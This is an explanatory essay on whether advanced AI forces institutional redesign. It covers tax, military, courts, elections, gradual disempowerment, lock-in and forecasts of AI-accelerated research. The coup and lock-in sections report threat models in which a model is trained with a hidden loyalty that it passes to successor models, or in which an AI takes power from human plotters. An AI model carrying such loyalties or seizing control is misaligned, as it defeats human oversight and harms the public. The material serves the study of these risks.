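# Does advanced AI make it urgent to redesign society's institutions, and who should steer the change?

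## What would it mean to redesign society for advanced AI?

Some writers hold that advanced AI will oblige societies to rewrite their basic rules. Taxes, armies, courts and elections work as they do partly because of conditions that no law sets. Most households live on wages, soldiers can refuse orders, the parties to contracts are people or organisations of people, and rulers need the people they rule. AI may change these conditions. On this view, the same laws would then have different effects, and a country that kept them all would still become a different kind of society.

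Advanced AI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Related terms refer to different levels of ability. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2025) uses "transformative AI" to mean machines that can perform virtually all economically valuable work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, though most people who use the term mean something close to human ability in all areas. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

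In the American government, "superintelligence" now has a second meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, so it doesn't indicate how capable a system is. Officials have used it to describe America.gov, a portal where people ask questions about government services.

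An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. Each generation of systems helps build a better one, which then contributes more to building the next.

An institution is a lasting set of rules, written or unwritten, together with the bodies that apply them. Income tax and the secret ballot are examples. Institutional redesign is deliberate change to a society's basic rules, such as those that determine who holds power, how wealth is shared and who has rights. Steering is broader and means making or shaping the decisions that determine how AI develops and how institutions change in response. For example, a company that holds back a powerful model is steering AI's development without redesigning any institution.

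### The constitutional-moment argument

*AI as a Constitutional Moment*, a 2025 series of posts by "atb" on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the case for renegotiation. It opens with a thought experiment in which ten million alien refugees crash on Earth and cannot leave. They are enough like humans for coexistence to be possible, but their needs, values and abilities differ. Humans and aliens have to work out terms on which both can live well, and existing laws were not written for that task.

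The author calls such a period a constitutional moment, a time when a society has to renegotiate its basic structures, whether or not anyone drafts a document. Americans did this knowingly at their constitutional conventions, but the people of the first permanent settlements may have gone through something similar without noticing. A constitutional moment can last years, decades or even centuries. The MINT Lab, the research group of the philosopher Seth Lazar, uses the same phrase when it asks how people should live together in political communities once powerful AI exists.

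The author thinks renegotiation requires people to decide together what living well means, as well as to find out what works. They make those norms in the course of arguing about them. The author leans towards moral anti-realism, the view that no moral truths exist independently of us, but thinks people would need to decide together even if that view is wrong. Morality might leave several social arrangements open, and people would still have to choose among them. And values that an outside force imposed on humanity, even correct ones, would not be humanity's own. If this is right, no expert or AI system can settle the question for everyone else. The author presents this as a worldview to try on and says the aim is to communicate it, not to defend it, so its parts need separate support.

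The author gives three reasons why AI might bring on such a moment, and the first is how radical the change could be. AI will affect employment, health care, education and war at once. It may also add new agents to society, systems that pursue complex goals over long periods in messy surroundings. More speculatively, some AI systems might become conscious, and people would then have to ask whether they could vote, or whether anyone may create them to serve. The author connects this with Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) based his account of the state on the rough equality of human abilities. Societies have so far developed their norms among members with broadly similar abilities, and AI could end that similarity.

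Speed is another reason. When factories moved from steam to electricity, companies had to build new plants, whereas AI runs largely in data centres and reaches its users over existing networks. Individuals can also adopt it without waiting for their employers or governments, as students have done in universities. And an intelligence explosion, if one came, would speed up everything else. The university example supports something narrower than fast adoption. Students changed how they write essays long before universities changed how they examine, so the technology strained an institution that barely changed. A gap of that kind is enough to support the author's argument.

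The remaining ground is the weakening of distributed power, a condition in which rulers depend on the labour and cooperation of many people, who can therefore constrain them. Thousands of people carry out an order from the top, and each official or soldier interprets it a little. Workers also supply the wealth and military strength that make a state powerful. This dependence has limited abuses by rulers, though *AI as a Constitutional Moment* concedes that it has not prevented terrible ones. AI could remove the limit by doing the work and carrying out the orders. A footnote acknowledges that automation that complements workers could instead raise the value of their labour, but a later post in the series describes the loss of distributed power as the default outcome of sufficiently advanced AI. This ground has the most definite mechanism of the three. It also doesn't require an intelligence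 explosion, because citizens who lost their leverage slowly would end up just as weak.

The author argues that a society would ideally change its basic rules slowly and cautiously. But what a rule does depends on its surroundings, so if those change radically and fast, an unchanged rule produces radically different results. The author compares this to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place.

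The argument is sound, but it applies only if AI really does change the surroundings that much. It removes the presumption that inaction is the cautious choice, but it gives no reason to think that any particular reform would do better, since a hurried rule can be worse than an outdated one. The author thinks being rushed has one advantage, because people who might grow used to a slow deterioration are more likely to react to a sudden one.

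The author thinks the urgent task is to get through the transition to advanced AI with society still able to deliberate, not to produce a finished blueprint quickly. That means avoiding catastrophe, keeping power distributed and preventing lock-in, a state in which some values, rulers or institutions become nearly impossible to change. Working out what a good society looks like would come afterwards and more slowly, perhaps from what the philosopher William MacAskill calls viatopia, an intermediate state on track for a very good future.

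The case doesn't depend on the shortest forecasts either. In 2025, the author wrote that they would be "extremely surprised" if AI matched expert humans at every intellectual task by 2030. (That is a stricter test than the one for advanced AI, which requires only most intellectual work.) The author still thought this was worth preparing for, given the stakes, and added that five years would not be enough time. AI short of AGI could also force a renegotiation.

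### Four institutions and the conditions beneath them

Taxation is the easiest example to make concrete because economists have studied it in detail. Governments in advanced economies raise most of their revenue from taxes on labour income and less from taxes on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood argue that if AI takes over a wide range of tasks, this revenue may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. They divide the change into two stages. In the first, AI displaces human workers but people are still the consumers, so taxes on consumption can become the main source of revenue. In the second, autonomous AGI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources to run and expand themselves. Taxing human consumption may then no longer raise enough revenue, because it is a small part of the economy.

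For that second stage, Korinek and Lockwood treat the tax on AGI systems as an optimal harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a forest. Timber cut today can be used now, but trees left standing grow into more timber later. The right rate of cutting depends on how heavily the owner discounts the future, and so does the right tax rate. The two economists use this framework to assess proposals such as taxes on robots, computing power and tokens (the units of text that language models process), as well as sovereign wealth funds.

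Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, disputes the forecast. She expects labour income to hold up and advises policymakers against changing the tax base on the assumption that it will fall. If wages did collapse, it would be hard to dispute that a wage-based tax system would lose revenue, and Korinek and Lockwood themselves say only that AI "may" erode the base. Long's objection applies more strongly to their shorter piece for Brookings, a think tank. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) says without qualification that the main burden of taxation "will have to shift away from labor".

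A government that wants troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that they might refuse, and that possibility alone restrains it, even if the constitution doesn't mention it. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025), a book on how democracies should adapt to AI, has a chapter titled "The end of implicit guardrails". The phrase fits this case because autonomous weapons would carry out the order unless someone had designed them to refuse.

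Better engineering does not solve the problem. Fisher asks how people should govern a society that runs on powerful AI, even if researchers succeed in making it safe and aligned to its users. In the military, that success makes the problem worse, because a force that reliably does what its commander wants has nobody in it who would refuse an order. Redesign would mean writing rules to replace the check that human soldiers provided. For instance, a law might list the orders that military systems must reject and require several independent officials to approve any change to the list.

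Courts assign legal responsibility to a person or a corporate body, such as a company or a state. When an AI system breaks a contract, they hold the developer, the owner or the user responsible. That works while one of them is in control. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, describes a firm in which AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the manufacturing. (The essay gives its author's views, not necessarily OpenAI's.) If human managers only slow such a firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. A court could still fine the company, but it would struggle to find anyone inside who had made the decision.

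Recognising AI systems as legal agents would raise its own difficulties. According to the sequence on constitutional moments, nobody knows how to count AI systems. One model may run as thousands of copies, and if each copy had a vote or a right to property, the model's owner would have a reason to make more. A separate question is whether AI systems could be owed protection for their own sake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI agents and digital minds among its "grand challenges", alongside AI takeover and the concentration of power.

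Elections are the hardest of the four to judge, because they could continue while having less and less effect on what the government does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) compares a state that runs on AI to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens' taxes. Rentier states tend to respond less to what citizens want, and the same might be true of a government that no longer needed people as officials, police or taxpayers. Citizens can question a human official, but reviewing decisions made by AI may require more AI, and oversight boards could keep meeting without controlling much. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios of this kind, describes their political endpoint as an effective state with no working means of democratic participation.

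The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway has large oil revenues and a secure democracy, which suggests that institutions already strong when the money arrives can survive it. Seb Krier, an AI policy researcher quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2026), imagines a more hopeful future in which a local councillor has a thousand AI agents and residents have better tools for holding that councillor to account. Such tools would help people find out what their rulers are doing, but would not by themselves give rulers a reason to care. Krier's point is strongest while governments still need their citizens, because better-informed voters could then use their leverage to secure protections that will outlast it.

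### Need, urgency and direction

Arguments about AI and institutions often mix three questions: whether institutions need to change, whether the change is urgent, and who should direct it. An exchange in November 2026 raised all three. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that what humanity did "over the next year" would have great consequences. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and called on the whole industry to leave its "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari replied that Congress must rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Both think change is needed soon, but Wang looks to the AI industry to act, while Ansari wants Congress to restrain it.

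Different evidence bears on each question. Whether institutions need to change depends on whether the conditions they rely on will fail, and Long and the two economists disagree about that. Some critics doubt that anyone can usefully study this in advance. They say such speculation feeds hype, distracts from present harms, treats technology's course as inevitable and rests on predictions that will turn out false. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Lazar answers that the work is defensible if it keeps to possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now. The four examples above mostly stay within that limit, but votes for conscious machines do not.

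The urgency of reform depends on how fast conditions are changing compared with how long reform takes, and on whether a late reform would still work. This can differ between institutions. A parliament could plausibly raise consumption taxes after wages had begun to fall, though it would face some painful budgets. But citizens who have lost control over the army can't regain it through late reform, because the people they would need to persuade no longer depend on them.

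No forecast can settle who should direct the change, because that question is partly about legitimacy, the moral right to make decisions that bind other people. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) attacks a story he attributes to technology's "prophets", in which superintelligence is inevitable and only its makers can keep humanity safe from it. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the makers' claim to authority. People can also move from accepting the prediction to accepting the authority without making that step explicit. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He told her that he did not want humanity to end up under the permanent rule of a benevolent AI, but saw no other option because nobody could now stop superintelligence.

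## How could the chance to shape the outcome be lost?

The AI builder in Teslo's account thought the choice about superintelligence had already been lost. Societies can lose such choices in several ways, some much harder to reverse than others. A city built around cars can still change, at great expense, but the subjects of a ruler whose soldiers never disobey may never regain a say. Writers on AI describe losses across this range, and a mild one can make a severe one more likely.

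### Choices that become expensive to reverse

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to limit later ones by becoming hard to reverse. Railways are a familiar example. British companies laid tracks of different widths until Parliament settled the "gauge war" with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War. *Why do we need social singularity?* recounts that the Union's victory did much to make one of them standard. That gauge didn't have to be the best, because builders had a reason to match each new line to its neighbours, and every mile of matching track raised the cost of changing. A country can still re-lay its railways if it is willing to pay, so this kind of path dependence makes change expensive but not impossible.

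David Collingridge argued in *The social control of technology* (1980) that people can easily change a new technology's course early on, but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. USC Dornsife's *Erik van Der Vleuten talks about the unintended consequences of technology* gives the example of the car, whose direction was still open in Henry Ford's day. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, adds that some people may understand a technology's effects early, but only those who work closely on developing it. With AI, those people would mostly be the staff of a few companies.

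Collingridge thought that entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale make mature technologies inflexible. Suppose a welfare agency replaces its caseworkers with an AI system. In the first year, the agency could cancel the contract. Ten years later, the caseworkers have other jobs, nobody has trained successors, and courts and hospitals have organised their own work around the system's decisions. If the agency then discovers that the system treats some claimants unfairly, it will need years to fix the problem.

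Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions that people could later reverse or correct, rather than rely on better forecasts. A law that expires unless legislators renew it follows the same principle. But some choices about AI can't be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it can't recall the copies.

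*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and the people in control, and notes that Collingridge himself criticised it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the tension between knowledge and control runs deeper than his version suggests. It compares his version, which emphasises the order of events, with one by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that emphasises uncertainty. If the uncertainty persists, waiting means losing control while learning little. This is a real possibility with AI, because developers keep replacing their models, and what a government learns about one generation may not hold for the next.

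### Losing influence gradually

The welfare agency could still go back, because it kept the power to decide. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people might lose that power too. People can influence companies through boycotts, but they also have influence over both companies and rulers simply because they are needed. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour. Companies have therefore had to employ people and sell to them.

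People could gradually lose the chance to shape the outcome, even without a plot or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments gains an advantage over one that waits for human approval, so the slower firm copies it or shrinks. When young people expect employers to automate a skill, they stop learning it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate. Governments face similar pressure from their rivals. Each decision can make sense to the person making it, and every AI system involved may do just what its owner asked.

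A remedy in one part of society can cause problems in another. If wages disappear, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the state just as it came to depend less on them. Companies that grew rich from automation could also spend their profits on influencing policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

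There is no clear point at which the economy and the state stop serving ordinary people, and people may notice late. In one simplified model in the paper, wages first rise as AI spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. The paper calls the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible" because people would need strikes, tax revenue or the threat of revolt to regain it, and by then AI would have made all of these ineffective.

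*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, when people who lose their livelihoods also organise to resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rural workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. American screenwriters demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than those threatened by earlier automation. The paper also expects the United States, China and the European Union to diverge because their institutions differ so much, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss that would be global and permanent.

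These cases show that resistance is likely, and its absence is a gap in the scenario. They don't show that resistance succeeds. Even by the critique's account, the direct impact of both machine-breaking revolts was often short-lived. Strikes work by withholding labour, so they are strongest before AI can replace the strikers, and the workers AI replaces early will be the first to lose this leverage.

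### Seizure of power by a small group

A coup could remove the chance to shape the outcome much more quickly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let coup organisers do without the soldiers and officials they have always needed.

One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. A president could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that follow the president's instructions, calling each step modernisation. Elections and courts might remain, but the systems would not refuse an order to ignore them.

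Secret loyalties are harder to detect. Someone with enough access at an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its users. The loyalty might go unnoticed until the model was running in ministries or the armed forces. If the model also helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Even without a hidden loyalty, exclusive access to powerful AI can be enough for a few people to take away everyone else's chance to shape the outcome. They might control systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. This would give them the equivalent of a huge expert staff that nobody outside the group could consult, and outsiders couldn't learn what it was working on.

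At first, a coup may settle only who rules. Ordinary coups can collapse when troops change sides, but that is no longer possible once the new rulers can police and supply the country without human help. The safest time to intervene is before anyone deploys the AI systems, because a model with a hidden loyalty can do far less damage while it controls no weapons. The plotters would also be at risk. Once they had replaced the people who might have restrained them, nobody would be left to restrain the AI, and a system with different aims could take power from them.

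### How a regime could preserve itself

A group that wins power can later lose it. With AI's help, however, an institution could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions, according to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

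They define lock-in by how much an event reduces uncertainty about the long-term future. An event locks in some feature of that future if many outcomes were possible before it and only a much smaller set remains likely afterwards. A definition based on what people are able to change would exclude the important case of a dictator who could reform the state at any moment but never will.

The institution needs an accurate record of its aims. Written texts preserve too little, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought of a new technology. An AI system that had learned the founders' aims in detail could judge cases they never imagined. A digital emulation of a founder's brain could do the same, if anyone learned to make one.

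Such a mind is data, and computers can protect data by keeping several copies and going by the majority. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has an independent 1 in 100 chance of corruption. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 3 in 10,000, and with five it is about 1 in 100,000. Calculations need protection too, but the extra computation is manageable. With error correction, the number of operations in a task grows from *w* to a number proportional to *w* log *w*. Corruption is not independent when an earthquake or fire destroys every copy at a site, so the institution would spread its copies around the world.

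A dominant institution must also act on its aims. Human staff have purposes of their own, but the institution could replace them with AI systems designed to pursue only its goals. Nobody yet knows how to build such systems reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem than AI companies do, because it wouldn't need superhuman systems and could use slow, expensive checks while banning faster rivals.

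A system that keeps learning might still develop different goals. The institution could then reload the original version and have it examine the current one. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. If that still seemed risky, the institution could forbid the lines of thought that caused trouble, or stop technological progress altogether.

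The remaining task is to prevent disruption. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes at this point that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then assign an AI watcher to every person. In 2022, computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's could be rented for about $10 an hour, and the paper predicts that the price will fall. Much less surveillance might be enough if it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. MacAskill adds that rulers might not need surveillance at all if they could design the next generation, which would be mostly AI, to approve of them.

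Finnveden and colleagues also explain why future regimes might last longer than past ones. A world government would face no foreign states, which can bring down a regime by force or by example. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and they cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Rulers die and their successors change course, but AI systems need not die, and medicine might end human ageing. Successful rebels have often had the army's help, or at least its consent, but AI loyal to the regime would give them neither. New technologies have changed people's values, as when printing helped spread Protestantism, but a dominant regime could survive such changes or prevent them.

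The evidence on ageing is mixed. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the paper also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing ended, presumably because most fall for other reasons first. To last, a regime would have to remove nearly all the causes of instability together.

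*AGI and Lock-in* claims that this is feasible, not that it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change, or perhaps most people would reach similar values after enough thought, which would make early events matter less. The paper also doesn't claim that stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI existed. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure that AI systems could be kept faithful to their aims, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that institutions could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, where a regime could stop all change. They think the arguments support a probability of at least 20 per cent that this stability could last for trillions of years.

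This kind of lock-in could fix anything from a ban on one weapon to a complete constitution. Outsiders would lose their power to undo it once AI did all the work the regime needed to survive, because their refusal to cooperate could no longer hurt the regime. Citizens might still change things by voting, but only if the builders had designed the system to carry out the result.

### A lead that becomes permanent

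All this assumes a dominant power, and MacAskill explains how a small lead could produce one. In an intelligence explosion, a country a few months ahead would gain more ability each month than its rivals did, until they could no longer resist it. This depends on progress continuing to accelerate and on rivals failing to copy the leader's methods. If progress slowed, the rivals could catch up.

The leaders wouldn't need to start with the technology for permanent rule. A government secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then use those twenty years to prepare for the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

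How long a regime lasts can depend heavily on whether its risk of overthrow declines over time. In an invented example, one regime faces a steady 1 per cent risk each year, which gives it about an even chance of lasting 69 years and makes it almost certain to fall within a thousand. A second regime faces a 10 per cent risk over its first decade as a whole, 5 per cent over the next twenty years, 2.5 per cent over the forty after that, and so on. It has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. The two face almost the same danger in their first ten years, so their opponents might not realise which one they were living under until it was too late.

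Claims on space could make a lead permanent without a dictatorship. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, their first owners could keep them indefinitely, and ownership would change only through trade or gifts. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill thinks minutes or hours of the sun's energy would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so settlement might begin soon after an intelligence explosion.

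This mechanism is the most speculative, because it rests on a guess about weapons that nobody has built. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways past them. But if the guess is right, the time to agree on a fair allocation is before the first launches, while nobody has holdings to protect.

MacAskill isn't confident that any of these things will happen. He estimates that the variance in how valuable the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. That figure is his personal judgement, and he offers no model to support it.

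### Fallen regimes, rival powers and lock-in worth having

Many regimes that seemed permanent have fallen, but past rulers all grew old and depended on human supporters, so their fall is weak evidence against lock-in by rulers who escaped both limits. MacAskill offers a weaker reply to the historical record, that a roulette ball also moves wildly but always settles. The comparison shows that constant change can stop, but it gives no reason to think that history works like a roulette wheel.

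The record is still a reason for caution, because a regime that removed every known threat could fall to one it had overlooked. For example, Finnveden and colleagues themselves suggest that a computer attack might cause worldwide problems in a highly centralised world that it wouldn't cause in a divided one.

Rival powers are a bigger obstacle to lock-in. If several countries have comparable AI, none has the dominance that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. Each could support dissidents in the others or sabotage their systems, and its prosperity might make the others' citizens doubt their rulers. MacAskill answers that countries could jointly build AI to enforce a treaty on them all. But each would have to verify that the others' military and police systems were loyal to the treaty, which would take a much better understanding of how AI systems work than anyone has now. He also argues that if defence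 became much easier than attack, several regimes could entrench themselves side by side.

That second possibility doesn't require governments to trust each other, so it is harder to dismiss. A stable balance of power could preserve dictatorships as easily as democracies. Competition also pushes governments to hand decisions to AI, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Rivalry therefore offers some protection against a single world ruler, but it may do little to protect people whose own government no longer needs them.

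Some lock-in may be desirable. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights as something people might want to guarantee for a very long time, and think some stability may be needed to stop bad values from being locked in later. They suggest an institution that resists change except through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. A constitution that permanently protected free elections and free speech would come close to this, because it would preserve the means by which people change everything else.

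People with terrible values can also argue for locking them in. MacAskill observes that failing to lock in your values might seem reckless if a fascist regime could take over later, and that a fascist could say the same about liberal democracy. Tools that could make rights permanent would work equally well for a crusade like Pope Innocent III's against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. That crusade killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

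Even good founders could make too much permanent. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have shaped the very long-term future if the United States builds AI-enforced institutions on the liberal values in its Constitution. He says those values have lasted in modified form. One modification was the abolition of slavery, which a perfectly enforced constitution of 1789 might have prevented.

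## How strong is the case that time is short?

Even a permanent loss is no reason to hurry if it is centuries away. Writers who think it is close point mainly to the speed of AI progress, and especially to what would happen once AI could do scientific research. A separate debate, older than today's AI systems, is about whether people should ever believe they live at the turning point of history.

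### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They start from a difference in growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The supply of AI labour depends on how many copies of a model companies can run. Companies' computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold each year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends allow 25 times as many copies each year, which is growth of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the human rate.

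The price of using a language model fell about 500-fold in less than three years. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when it came out in late 2022. By early 2025, people could run a faster and better model for about $0.04 per million tokens.

While AI does only a small share of the world's research, even this growth adds little to the total. It starts to matter at parity, when AI systems together contribute as much research effort as all human researchers. From then on, total effort grows at close to the AI rate instead of 4 per cent.

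Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work and discoveries get harder as a field advances. To allow for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model in which technology's growth rate is proportional to *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4, where *S* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by a steady 1.25 per cent a year (0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4).

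MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate in a footnote how much research effort would have to grow for progress to be ten times faster for a decade. Effort must first jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year, or 29-fold over the decade, because discoveries keep getting harder. The total increase is about 620-fold, or nearly one doubling a year.

They compare this requirement with two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. In the aggressive one, parity comes early, companies can still enlarge their training runs, and AI research keeps producing better AI.

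| Growth per year after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing power for running models | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | 5x | 25x |
| AI research effort over the decade | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |
| Human researchers | 1.04x | 1.04x |

Even the conservative scenario exceeds the requirement by a factor of more than ten thousand. In the model, it produces over three hundred years of progress in a decade.

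This margin is wide enough to absorb large errors, but not a hundredfold slowdown in AI progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that research effort would still grow far faster than before after such a slowdown. But at a hundredth of the current rate, effort would grow by 24 per cent a year and multiply by less than nine over ten years, which wouldn't produce a century of progress in a decade.

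The model also assumes that research is only thinking, although researchers need laboratories and have to wait for results. Smarter researchers can't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold. They also argue that AI could design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Overall, they judge a century of progress in a decade "more likely than not", provided that companies keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down.

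Another footnote shows how much depends on the choice of model. AI researchers might take on the tasks that can be done in parallel, until adding more researchers barely helps because the remaining experiments must happen one after another. In one model of this, a ten million-fold increase in effort raises technological growth to 19.6 per cent a year. A tenfold speed-up needs about 15 per cent, so little margin remains. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case then "no longer seems clear", especially if discoveries also keep getting harder.

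The calculation starts from the point where AI matches the best human researchers, so it can't be used to predict when that will happen. One version of the paper calls this "fairly likely" within the coming years, while another says within the coming decade or two. The difference hardly affects the claim that technology would accelerate, but it matters a great deal to a parliament deciding whether to start a ten-year reform now.

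### Why institutions would fall behind

Faster progress would cause less trouble if everything sped up together. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. In that timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

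If technology advanced ten times faster and people also thought and talked ten times faster, history would take the same course in less time. But people can't speed up that way, so they would have a tenth as much time to think about and discuss each invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the twentieth century's inventions while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

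Institutions add their own delays. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one cause may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology advanced at ten times its normal pace, a one-month delay would matter as much as a ten-month delay does now, and a tax reform that took a decade would span as much technological change as a century does at the normal pace.

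AI advisers could shorten some of these delays by drafting laws or summarising evidence. Governments can also act quickly, as they do in wars and epidemics, but they usually do so by consulting fewer people, which is a poor way to make rules that everyone must live under. Legislators would still need time to understand a proposal, and voters would need time to object. The case that time is short is therefore strongest for reforms that depend on broad agreement, because those are the hardest to rush.

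### What the measurements of 2026 show

If AI is approaching parity in research, it should be getting better at long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated from METR's finding that horizons were doubling about every seven months to estimate that AI could automate many month-long intellectual tasks within three to six years.

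The trend has since become steeper, but also harder to measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks. The best-known measure of AI's progress towards long projects therefore can't show whether the trend has continued beyond that point.

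A long time horizon also doesn't prove that a model can do research. Test tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas researchers must choose what to work on, coordinate with other teams and wait days for an experiment to finish. Evidence from inside AI companies is closer to real research, but the companies themselves supply most of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects some of this evidence. In Anthropic's comparisons of decisions about AI research, its 2025 models beat human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, since a good idea may need only a few.

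Cunningham and colleagues, a team from METR and several universities, also try to measure whether AI has begun to accelerate its own progress. They show that a machine able to design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. The first generation of AI systems that do research might build a second that performs twice as well, which might then build a third that performs only 1.5 times as well as the second, and so on until progress faded. For acceleration to sustain itself, AI must be able to speed up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power for training.

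The feedback loop has three links. Research produces better algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models make research more productive. The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put the strength of the first link at 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the second at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The loop then sustains itself if one extra point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would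 have crossed the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

They roughly estimate the real figure at 9 per cent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. An increase of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives about a fourfold gain.

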